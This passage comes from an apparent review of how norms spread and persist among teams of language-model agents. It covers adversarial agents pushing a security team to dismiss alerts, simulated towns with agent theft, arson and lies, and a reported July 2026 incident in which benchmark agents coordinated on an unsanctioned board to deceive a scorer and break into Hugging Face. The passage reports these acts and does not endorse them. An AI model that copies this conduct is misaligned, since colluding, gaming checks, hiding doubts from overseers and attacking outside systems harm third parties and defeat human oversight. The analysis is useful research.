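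When the adversaries gave no arguments, the attack raised dismissals by 7 points with reasons hidden and 1 point with reasons visible. That fits the idea that honest reasons mainly counteract the adversaries' arguments, though there were only four runs of each kind.

A stricter experiment used the alert whose log line had arrived. After 15 peaceful rounds, the researchers copied each team's state and continued from it twice, for 60 rounds each time, once with six adversaries and once without. Agents saw honest colleagues' decisions with either the colleagues' real reasons, random words of the same length, or nothing beside them. Each version had six runs.

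| Shown with honest decisions | Dismissals, no attack | Dismissals, attack | Rise | Attacked runs that reached capture | Average rounds to capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 56% | 70% | 14 points | 6 of 6 | 19.7 |
| Real reasons | 62% | 65% | 3 points | 6 of 6 | 16.5 |
| Random words | 37% | 51% | 14 points | 1 of 6 | 55.5 |

The average counts a run that never reached capture as 60 rounds. Teams that saw real reasons reached capture 39 rounds sooner than teams that saw random words, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The attack again had less effect on teams that saw real reasons, but they started so much closer to the capture threshold that a small effect was enough. Five of these six teams crossed it even without an attack.

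The comparison with hidden reasons is less clear. Capture came about three rounds sooner with real reasons here, but in a previous set of eight runs the median capture came 19 rounds later with them. In the stricter experiment, attacked teams that saw real reasons also dismissed less on average than those that saw none, so their average does not reflect the earlier captures.

Nobody has explained why random words made agents so much more cautious. Text can influence a model without being a relevant argument, and relevant reasons can do harm. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of small models, including the same Llama model. They report that in the worst configuration, seeing peers' reasoning led agents to abandon up to 70% of previously correct answers. Whether an operator should show agents one another's reasons therefore depends on how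 those reasons affect the particular team on the particular kind of alert. A trial to test this has to include a period without an attack.

Magistrali and Shani also tried making agents rely partly on private judgement, by averaging the probabilities an agent gave with its memory hidden and with it visible. In two pilot runs, neither team reached capture in 60 rounds of attack. But averaging reduced the attack's effect on dismissals by only 1.6 points, short of the 3-point minimum they had set. With its memory hidden, the model dismissed this alert only 28% of the time, so averaging moved the team further from capture but left it almost as responsive to the adversaries as before.

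## Whether a changed norm lasts after its cause is removed

If the operator of the security team finds the compromised agents and shuts them down, the honest agents may return to escalating the ambiguous alert, or they may keep dismissing it because their colleagues do. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on this. De Marzo and colleagues found groups that kept the new opinion, while the teams that Magistrali and Shani tested went back to roughly their old dismissal rate.

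### Groups that stay changed

De Marzo and colleagues used 35 stubborn agents to move 50 Gemma agents to the opinion "biological sex classification". After the stubborn agents were removed, the regular agents kept that opinion. They could not remember the stubborn agents, whose influence remained only in the list of current opinions that each agent read before choosing. Each agent saw a large majority for the new opinion and chose it again, which kept the majority in place for the next agent.

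A group shows hysteresis when it does not return to its earlier state after the pressure that changed it ends. The term is from physics, where a standard example is iron that stays magnetised after the magnet is removed.

For example, in the mean-field model, a security team of 50 agents with $\beta=2$ and a slight lean towards escalation ($h=0.1$) keeps escalating until 15 committed dismissers have joined, and then switches to dismissing. If the operator removes all 15, about 96% of the team still dismisses. The team returns to escalation only after the operator adds six agents that always escalate. With any number of committed agents between 14 dismissers and five escalators, the team can stay in either state, depending on which one it was in before. The outward and return paths therefore form a loop on a graph of the team's opinion against the number of committed agents.

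De Marzo and colleagues traced such a loop for the gender question, with three cycles of adding and withdrawing stubborn agents on each side. The loop alone is not conclusive, because they allowed only 50 updates after each change and averaged over the next 25. If each update involves one agent, as in their other simulations, an agent updated only once or twice per setting. At that pace, a group that settles slowly would trace a loop even if it had only one stable state. The withdrawal experiment is better evidence because the group kept its new opinion with no stubborn agents present.

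In the loop experiment, enough stubborn agents holding the old norm reversed such shifts, although the abstract describes them as irreversible. An operator can restore a norm the same way, by adding stubborn agents that hold it, and can remove those agents once the team has returned to the norm.

On renewable energy, the regular agents went back to their old opinion after the 225 stubborn agents left, even though the stubborn agents had outnumbered them by more than four to one. Stubborn agents affect how far a group moves while they are present, but where it settles after they leave depends on the regular agents' own response curve. Here the group moved back because Gemma's leaning towards renewable energy is too strong for the group to have a resting state on the fossil-fuel side.

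If the security team's leaning were $h=0.4$ instead of 0.1, it would be above the limit of about 0.27 for $\beta=2$. Suppose all its agents were dismissing when the attackers left. Dismissals would fall to 92% after one round, in which every agent updates once, and then to 85%, 77%, 63%, 37% and 7% over the next five rounds. Because the decline is slow at first, an operator who checked after two rounds might wrongly conclude that the change was permanent.

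A team can also escape a lasting bad state by chance, but larger teams take much longer. With $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$, a team of twelve stuck on dismissal returns to escalation after about 130 rounds on average, where each agent updates once per round. A team of 50 takes tens of thousands of rounds on average.

### Teams that return

Magistrali and Shani ran teams of twelve agents, six of them adversaries, until each team was captured. They then replaced the adversaries with honest agents that had empty memories, converted them into honest agents with memories from the captured team, or removed them, leaving six agents. They ran each version four times.

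| Treatment of the adversaries | Final dismissal rate | Runs that ended within 5 points of their own earlier rate | Rounds to leave the captured state | Runs captured again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced | 52% | 4 of 4 | 3–4 | 0 of 4 in 55 rounds |
| Converted | 55% | 3 of 4 | 3–6 | 0 of 4 in 60 rounds |
| Removed | 54% | 1 of 4 | 3–9 | 4 of 4 in 90 rounds |

All three averages are close to the 54% that the model predicted for a team without adversaries. The converted teams are the most informative because all twelve agents began the recovery with memories of the captured period. Replacing agents is an easier test because half the team then has no such memories.

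All four teams in the removal group later re-entered the captured state, between rounds 48 and 56, but none was in it at the end. If six agents each dismissed independently 54% of the time, a new capture would take nearly 400 rounds on average, so these teams fluctuated far more than independent agents would. One likely reason is that each agent had only five possible partners, so a few dismissals could quickly fill most of the team's memories. It is still odd that four separate runs relapsed within nine rounds of one another.

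The evidence for full recovery is weaker than the averages suggest. Magistrali and Shani's forecast ranges were so wide that, under their model, at most one in a thousand four-run averages would fall outside them. When they repeated the replacement test with eight runs, the final average again fell within the range. But during the 55 rounds of recovery, the average never stayed within five points of its earlier level for five rounds in a row, and only four of the eight teams ended close to their own earlier rates. They call this result inconclusive.

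They also tested whether a longer attack has a more lasting effect, replacing six adversaries after either 5 or 30 rounds. After another 30 rounds, dismissal rates were 52.9% and 53.1%, respectively. On the alert whose log line was still missing, the attacks had pushed dismissals to nearly 60%, but the rates then fell almost all the way back, to 25% after the short attack and 23% after the long one. The forecast of the attack itself had failed badly on this alert.

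### Why both results can be true

Two copies of a team, one just released from an attack and one never attacked, may have different dismissal rates. If the slope of the response map $F$ is below 1 everywhere, each step shrinks that difference until the copies end up at the same rate, and the attack has no lasting effect. If the slope exceeds 1 over part of the range, the difference can grow there, and the copies may settle in different states.

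Near the unattacked team's resting point, Magistrali and Shani's fitted slope was 0.47, so a difference of 18 percentage points, about what their model predicts for six adversaries, would shrink to 8, then 4, then 2. The fitted curve's slope is at most 0.904, which rules out a second resting state in the model. However, the uncertainty interval for that bound extends slightly above 1, so a second state remains possible.

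However, the bound is a worst case and depends on the sparsest part of the data, the 185 decisions by agents that remembered five dismissals. Without adversaries, the steepest slope was about 0.61 (interval 0.57 to 0.67) over the dismissal rates that the fitted curve can produce. This makes the case for a single resting state stronger than the bound alone does, at least for this model, alert and memory length.

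De Marzo and colleagues' groups probably had steeper response maps for several reasons. Each agent saw the opinions of all 49 others, while a security agent remembered five encounters. The opinion labels also came without evidence, so an agent had little else to go on. The two studies agree on the one model they share, Llama 3.1 8B. In De Marzo and colleagues' tests, it followed the majority less strongly than larger models did and returned to its preferred side on the gender question.

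Sampling temperature may contribute too. Magistrali and Shani ran their teams at 0.7, while De Marzo and colleagues used 0.2. Recalculating the security agents' curve for 0.2 raises the bound to 1.19, which makes a second resting state possible, but nobody ran the security teams at that temperature. De Marzo and colleagues found little difference between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 in their setting.

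### Long memories

Each security agent has two encounters per round on average and remembers the last five, so its memory covers about two and a half rounds. An agent that has faced adversaries for 30 rounds remembers no more of them than one that has faced them for five. The comparison of short and long attacks is therefore weak evidence about agents that keep a diary for months.

A longer memory delays recovery. With 100 slots and two encounters per round, the last record of the attack would take about 50 rounds to disappear.

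Giving agents more memory can also create a second resting state, because larger samples strengthen the group's influence on each agent. Suppose agents have $\beta=1.2$, no leaning, and the same response to a given proportion of dismissals however many encounters they remember. With five remembered encounters, the slope at an even split is 0.99, so the team has one resting state. With twenty, the slope is about 1.1 and the team has two. An operator who gives agents more memory to make them better informed could make a bad norm permanent.

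The effect of memory also depends on which agents interact. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each connected to three neighbours, and let them remember 2, 5 or 10 encounters. With longer memory, decentralised networks took longer to settle. Centralised or tightly clustered networks settled faster, but into several competing conventions. This suggests that different parts of a company's agent network could hold on to different norms, so an operator who sees one part recover shouldn't assume that the rest has. However, the experiment didn't test recovery after a cause was removed.

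### Newcomers who learn from veterans

Norms can also outlast everyone who started them. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell studied this in 1961 with an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People in their laboratory normally saw about four inches of movement. Confederates announced 15 or 16 inches, and the real participants in their groups gave exaggerated estimates too. The experimenters then replaced the confederates one at a time with new participants, and after that replaced the earlier participants. The exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last confederate left, but it gradually faded as each newcomer judged a little closer to the natural value than the people they had learned from.

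In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), MacNeil and Sherif argued that the planted norm had been too extreme and too narrow to last. They planted wider norms in groups of four, centred on either 12 or 18 inches. The natural estimate was about 4.5 inches. They replaced one member after every 30 judgments. The table counts generations from the first one with no confederates.

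| Generation | Estimates within the 12-inch norm (9–15) | Estimates within the 18-inch norm (15–21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91% | 63% |
| 2 | 83% | 28% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% |
| 8 | 27% | 2% |

By the fourth generation, everyone who had sat with a confederate had left, yet most estimates still fell within the 12-inch norm. The gap between the average estimate and the natural value shrank by about 12% per generation. Under the 18-inch norm, the gap shrank by almost a third per generation at first, then by about 14% once the average was closer to the natural value. Each condition had only two groups, so these rates are rough, but the difference between the norms is large.

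Such norms decay because people have a natural estimate to return to. Where several options work equally well, an arbitrary choice can last much longer. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan in which three players, without communicating, had to choose numbers that added up to a target. Groups that started with a difficult procedure had switched to easier ones by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it for all eleven generations, although other procedures were just as easy. Gemma's two opinion pairs differ in a similar way, because the model leans strongly in one pair and less strongly in the other.

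Poor feedback also helps a norm survive. In *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Eve (2014) asked people to build tall towers from spaghetti and modelling clay and paid them by height. The builders worked in chains of five, and each saw photographs of the two previous towers. The experimenter built the two towers that the first builder saw, both to a set design. In some chains, builders believed that their tower would undergo structural tests before it was measured, though no tests took place. The third to fifth builders in these chains still copied the original design, whereas in the other chains its influence had disappeared by then. The effect held whichever design a chain started with, although one design produced taller towers. A security team rarely learns whether a dismissed alert was a real intrusion, so a norm of dismissing alerts may persist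 even after team members have been replaced several times.

Experiments that replace language model agents have mostly measured knowledge, and how much knowledge is retained depends more on the form of the handover than on the replacement itself. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents explored 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight rounds and kept its full history, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. After eight agents, the chain had learned only about as much as the single agent had after four rounds. When each new agent instead received the complete record, the chain did as well as the single agent.

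If norms are passed on the same way, an operator who replaces every agent but keeps the full log should expect the old habits to return. Short notes would preserve those habits less accurately, but the altered habits would not necessarily be safer. Liu found that most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was greatest. A chain of notes might keep the norm "dismiss backup alerts" long after losing the reasons for it and its exceptions.

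*Language and Experience* (2025) reports a related effect across ten generations of agents that learned games from their predecessors' messages. Performance generally improved, but scores sometimes dropped, and a message that described only one of two workable strategies could steer later agents away from the other.

### Shared files and written rules

A written record can preserve a norm without any veterans. MacNeil and Sherif contrast English spelling, which has kept its awkward rules for centuries, with a custom in the American Army. Before the Second World War, soldiers addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"), but the custom almost disappeared within a year of wartime recruits arriving in large numbers. MacNeil and Sherif explain its disappearance by how arbitrary it had come to seem, but dictionaries probably help explain why the spelling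 rules have lasted.

For agents, the nearest equivalent is an instruction file. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that keep no memory between sessions. Every 30 minutes, an agent fetches a checklist from the platform and works through it. The platform changed its instructions six times during the study. New rate limits and content filters altered behaviour immediately, and a redesigned checklist halved the number of daily posts. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. This before-and-after evidence comes from one platform, but it suggests that behaviour depended much more on the instruction file than on which agents were present.

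Agents might also preserve a norm by enforcing it. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that Moltbook agents converged on norms specific to their communities and actively enforced them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found little sign of enforcement. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and open disagreement between comments and posts was extremely rare.

A log of past decisions influences agents less than an instruction does, but it can be very slow to change. If a log holds 1,000 entries and 96% are dismissals, the team would have to escalate 600 times in a row to bring the share of dismissals down to 60%. It would take far fewer escalations if agents saw only recent decisions.

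### Resetting, replacing and retraining

Suppose a team with $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$ is stuck at 96% dismissals, and the operator replaces its agents one at a time. Each newcomer reads its colleagues' decisions and dismisses with a probability of about 96%, so even replacing the whole team this way leaves the dismissal rate unchanged. To change the norm, the operator has to bring dismissals below about 60% at once. If new agents escalate 60% of the time when they can't see the log, nearly two thirds of the team would have to make a fresh decision without it before anyone reads the results.

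Clearing memories has the same weakness if the shared log remains, and it can destroy useful knowledge. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a method for repairing single agents with poisoned memories. The method weakens memories and then restores the harmless ones. The paper reports that without the restoration step, accuracy fell from 85% to 67% for one agent and from 61% to 38% for another, and one of the attacks on the second agent went back to succeeding every time. An operator who resets a team would therefore do better to remove only the records of the attack, if the logs show which those are.

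If a team has only one resting state and that state is good, the operator may need to do little more than remove the cause and wait for new memories to replace the old ones. Magistrali and Shani's results suggest replacing the compromised agents rather than just removing them, although four runs of each kind are too few to be sure.

Retraining can remove the bad resting state because it changes the response curve. With $\beta=2$, this would require agents to escalate more than 74% of the time when their colleagues are evenly split. None of these experiments retrained agents to restore a norm. A developer who tries it should include colleagues' decisions in the training examples, since an agent from a stuck team may answer well when alone and seem to need no correction. Training on the team's recent logs would be a mistake, because it could teach each agent to keep the habit even when alone.

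## Norm change in long-running agent worlds and in a real incident

Most of the experiments so far last for tens of rounds and give agents two options. Two records from 2026 are much closer to the security team's situation. One is Emergence World, the simulated town where agents lived for 15 days. The other is a message board that OpenAI's test agents set up in July, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. Shared habits formed and changed in both, but neither was designed to isolate one agent's effect on another, so the cause of a change is often unclear.

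### Five towns with the same rules

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town with ten agents in each. Four used one model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. All five towns had the same map, ten roles, starting resources and rules, which banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

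Agents could still break the rules. Each had tools for punching, stealing and setting buildings on fire, with descriptions that labeled these acts illegal or criminal, and each had some reason to use them. An agent died when its energy ran out, recharging cost credits, and a thief could take up to ten credits at once. The prompt listed punching among the ways to gain influence, but also labeled physical violence criminal. The crime rates therefore reflect the setting's incentives as well as the models' tendencies.

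| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting at the town hall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | Rose throughout the run | Between 55% and 85% in favour |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, with approval near 55% |
| Grok | 0 (all dead within four days) | Rose rapidly until the town died out | Few proposals, high approval |
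| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |

On the first day, agents in the Claude town proposed and passed about a dozen measures, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public research claims must be testable. These measures may reflect strong norms, or may have passed only because ten copies of one model reason alike. The mixed town is a better place to look for norms because it shows how the same model behaves among different neighbours.

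### Who changed in the mixed town

The table gives violations as a share of each model's actions.

| Model | Single-model town | Mixed town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and suggest that it works in both directions, with Claude agents behaving slightly worse alongside agents that run on other models. The claim about Claude rests on three violations in 8,168 actions. One agent, Kade, committed all three on day 10, after Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violation in 4,122 actions, and the town's second Claude agent committed none.

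Three acts in one quarrel are closer to one event than to three. Kade had acted 1,826 times in the Claude town. If the other nine agents there were about as active, the ten took about 18,000 actions in total. An event that happens once in 8,168 actions would have about a one-in-nine chance of not happening there, even if Claude agents behaved the same way in both places.

Kade also retaliated against one offender without taking up Flora's habits, which does not look like adopting a norm. The episode is still useful to a tester because nobody in the Claude town burned down a home, so watching Claude agents together for 15 days could not have shown how one responds to arson.

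The larger change was towards restraint. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the Grok town's rate. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the law-abiding majority around these agents. Most of the mixed town's agents did behave well, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of its 237 violations.

A simpler explanation is that the Grok agents had fewer fights to join. In the Grok town, one attack led to another. Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back within a minute, and within about 90 minutes the quarrels included theft and threats. An agent that mostly strikes back will seem peaceful among neighbours that seldom strike first. Its neighbours would have influenced its behaviour, but not through a norm against violence.

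The roles complicate the comparison too. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to create conflict, including through physical confrontations. A Grok agent held that role in the Grok town, and a Gemini agent held it in the mixed town. The Grok town's rate also covers only the few days before all its agents died. Akkil and colleagues do show that the model mattered more than the role in one case, since the "risk researcher" broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok and 0.07% when it ran on Claude.

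Gemini's fall from 5.3% to 4.2% is small compared with the differences between agents running the same model. In the mixed town, the three Gemini agents had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%.

All these figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the broad outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied. They present the results as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. A tenfold fall in one run is a good reason to test whether peaceful neighbours restrain a violent model, but it doesn't establish that they do.

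### No crimes, but the most verified deception

The Claude town had no crimes but more verified deception than any other town. To measure deception, Akkil and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions from the five towns and flag possible lies. They then checked each flag against the records of credits, votes and actions.

| Town | Confirmed | Impossible to check | False alarms | All flags |
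| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 18, plus 11 declared experiments | None | None | 29 |
| Gemini | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Mixed | 12 | 9 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok | 4 | None | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | None | None | None |

The typical lie was a plea for money. An agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would shut down, although the ledger showed that it still had some.

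The audit confirmed only 12 of 28 flags in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. Some of the false alarms were truthful complaints about a theft or a fire that the classifier mislabeled as fabricated accusations. An operator who acted on such flags would punish agents for reporting misconduct.

Claude's higher lie count may also overstate the difference. A plea sent to five neighbours counts as five lies, and the 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. All ten Claude agents survived to the end, so they had more time to lie. The Grok agents died out within four days, but they told four confirmed lies in that time, a daily rate not far below Claude's.

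The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days, and all 29 flags came after that. A tester who stopped after a week would have reported that the town was free of both crime and deception. Akkil and colleagues argue that the differences between towns were visible within the first week, which is true of crime but not of the Claude town's deception. It isn't clear whether the Claude agents copied the false pleas from one another, because ten copies of a model that all need credits could each arrive at the same trick independently.

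The eleven declared experiments are a clearer sign that what the group accepted had changed. In them, agents spread claims they knew were false to see how the others would react. The founding rules banned deception, but the agents had added articles on testable claims to their constitution, and these rewarded such experiments. Akkil and colleagues left the experiments out of the 18 because they think whether a sanctioned experiment is a violation depends on how "violation" is defined.

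Agents in the mixed town came to believe in a nonexistent neighbour, Lux. They had proposed creating this new agent, and the town hall's record listed the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival, and the characters played by the two Claude agents published a welcome letter. The audit counts one claim about Lux as misinformation, although an agent that had read the town hall's record could have believed it.

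The number of corrupt deals agents proposed also exaggerated how corrupt the towns were, so counting proposals is a poor way to measure what agents do. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to trade votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the audit found no completed bribes and two completed vote trades, one of which the recipient publicly repudiated and refunded.

### Phrases and names that spread

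Crimes and lies can benefit an agent, so two agents may turn to them independently. An odd phrase is easier to trace from one agent to another, because two agents have little reason to invent the same one.

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) followed groups of trading agents that posted to shared boards. On one board of Opus agents, the phrase "verify before use" reached seven members within about two hours of its first appearance and all ten by the next morning. On a board of Grok agents, the disclaimer "not a trade instruction" reached eight members within 71 minutes and eventually all ten. The agents often put this disclaimer directly above holdings that were nearly identical to other members', so its use did not show that they had decided independently.

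In both groups, the first agent to use the phrase had not seen a peer use it, and every later adopter had. This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because once most of a group uses a phrase, everyone left will have seen it. The comparison between boards is stronger evidence. Opus agents on a competitive board never used the Opus phrases, so the phrases were probably not the model's default wording, though the different task may also help explain their absence. The analysis excluded phrases that appeared in more than one group, so the remaining cases are easier to attribute to copying but can't be used to estimate how much of the agents' shared language came from it.

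A larger record comes from a small public German wiki. *More than Independent* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 17,000 edits to it in May and June 2026, although their developers had meant them only to read the internet. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used the wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

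Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so habits could pass from one agent to the next only through the wiki's pages. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses the wiki's complete public record, which shows what each agent could see before it wrote. The agents invented their own names by combining smaller pieces.

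The study fitted a simple copying model to each of three decisions, with one adjustable number per model. The models reproduced how often each piece of a name recurred and how a great many agents gathered on a few pages. They also reproduced the consistency within each page and the differences between pages. Copying whatever was on view was enough to produce most of this structure, without a goal or a leader.

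As with conformity, a good fit to totals can't prove that agents copied. The patchwork is stronger evidence, because the pages should have looked alike if every agent had followed the same built-in habits. The names were also distinctive enough to help trace the agents to other sites. According to Axios, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had an AI agent search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours of the first report on the wiki, Wiedermann-Möller was sharing other sites where such agents had posted.

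Shared surroundings don't always produce lasting agreement. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that influence was short-lived on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and that no stable consensus formed. Feng and colleagues saw more convergence, but within particular communities, which developed different templates for their posts. The two findings are compatible if agents copy the text they see. Two agents on a large social network may hardly ever read the same posts, while everyone who opens a wiki page sees the same text.

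### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a test program through one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

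The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

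An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. They didn't submit these answers, because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers produced this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the answers would have earned full marks. The agents spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how that scorer worked.

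The transcripts are unusually rich evidence, but the investigators could read only a small part of them. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the incident. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them. Most transcripts were missing small portions, and in about 7% of them the agents had faked some of the recorded actions, apparently as small tests.

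OpenAI also set the period under study, which ended on 13 July, and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators stand by their findings, but say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions.

### Rules the agents made for themselves

Nobody gave the board any rules, but its members developed many within days. They began messages with the same two letters so that the messages would sort to the top of a listing. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and they named an "owner" for each shared resource.

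The spread of personal inboxes shows both independent invention and copying. One agent created an inbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main listing had become too long. A colleague first used that second inbox another five hours later. Later that day, an agent inspected a third inbox seven minutes after its creation and decided to follow "this new convention". The investigators counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes up to the end of 13 July.

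Some agents took the rules seriously. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated because restoring it might break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It checked what the team had done before, announced a countdown, waited for any veto and then restored the file. The owner later thanked it. Other agents followed the form of a rule but not its purpose. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

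After an agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, members began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys that day. After the period under study, a new group of agents found the board and adopted the practice from messages their predecessors had left.

Agents on the board also came to expect sacrifice from one another. Some experiments could help the group only if an agent risked failing its own task, and recruiters looked for agents with little time left. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay, and another pressed it to "honor commit". The first agent noted in its private reasoning that fairness was a reason to go ahead, and it decided to do so.

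This is better evidence of a social norm in Bicchieri's sense than any matching game provides, because the agents wrote about what others expected of them and gave something up to meet those expectations. One reasoned, "We should obey collective." An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases. The willingness to cooperate may therefore have come from training, while the particular duties came from the board.

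Influence was very unequal. The board's founder passed its notes to a newly arrived agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. While active, this successor issued about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

### From about 20% to over 90%

The agents' interest in Hugging Face began as a side project. On 10 July some agents gained limited access, and by early the next morning about 20% of those active on the board were taking part. Then one agent reported a successful break-in and another confirmed it. Hundreds left other projects to join, and participation rose to over 90% of the 533 agents in the investigators' comparison, though some may have helped only briefly. All 533 had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. By the afternoon, most of the board's messages were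 about the attack.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
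| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful to share.

Agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One called it malicious and refused to take part. Another limited its actions on Hugging Face's systems but kept using its stolen access. A third asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a colleague vetoed it as social engineering.

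The veto shows that a public objection could change what an agent did. But most doubts stayed in private reasoning, where other agents couldn't read them. A newcomer to the board would have seen hundreds of colleagues taking part and very few objecting, which could have made the attack seem more widely accepted than it was. The investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. Some raised their concerns with the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

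### Influence or a shared motive

The rise from 20% to over 90% could have happened without a tipping point, at which a minority pulls everyone else along. Almost all the agents were copies of one model, and many had the same kind of broken task, so each may have attacked Hugging Face for its own reasons once it could.

Much of the evidence fits the rival explanation. OpenAI researchers said these models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. The July agents had started a different board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. Nearly all of the 100 sampled agents wanted something for their own task, and only 21 mentioned helping others. The board's members were also a selected group. They were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started, and many had found the board because they were already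 looking for a way to cheat. The figure of over 90% doesn't cover agents that never found the board.

But a shared motive can't explain the timing. On 9 and 10 July the agents were already copies of the same models with the same kinds of task, yet most of them were working on something else. The difference on 11 July was a message on the board, so the agents clearly affected one another.

They may have done so only by passing on information. If every agent had a 90% chance of joining once it learned that the break-in worked, regardless of how many others had joined, participation would rise to about 90% without any conformity. It would rise in much the same way if agents joined because their colleagues had. The number of participants and the news of success changed at almost the same time, so the 20% in the record is not an estimate of a minority threshold.

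The motive for the attack was partly social. The attack seemed worthwhile because the agents held a mistaken belief about the scorer. That belief came from the benchmark's paper, but newcomers also read it on the board, where it was stated as fact, and the founder's notes to its successor described the scorer as strict. Agents could not see their results after submitting, so they could not easily correct the error, much as Caldwell and Eve's tower builders kept an old design when they had little feedback. An agent working alone might have submitted the answer and received full marks.

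Private reasoning gives some direct evidence of conformity. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent cites both the impossible task and its peers' behavior, so the quote doesn't show which mattered more. Agents may also respond to social pressure without mentioning it in their reasoning, so the 21 mentions of peers could understate how often it influenced them.

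The shared model and broken tasks best explain why so many agents were ready to join the attack, and the news of success best explains when they joined. The case for influence in the stronger sense, where an agent acts because others do or expect it to, is most convincing for the inboxes, the vetoes and the sacrifices. How much this influence added to participation in the attack is unknown. We also can't tell from the attack whether the habit would have lasted, because many of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July.

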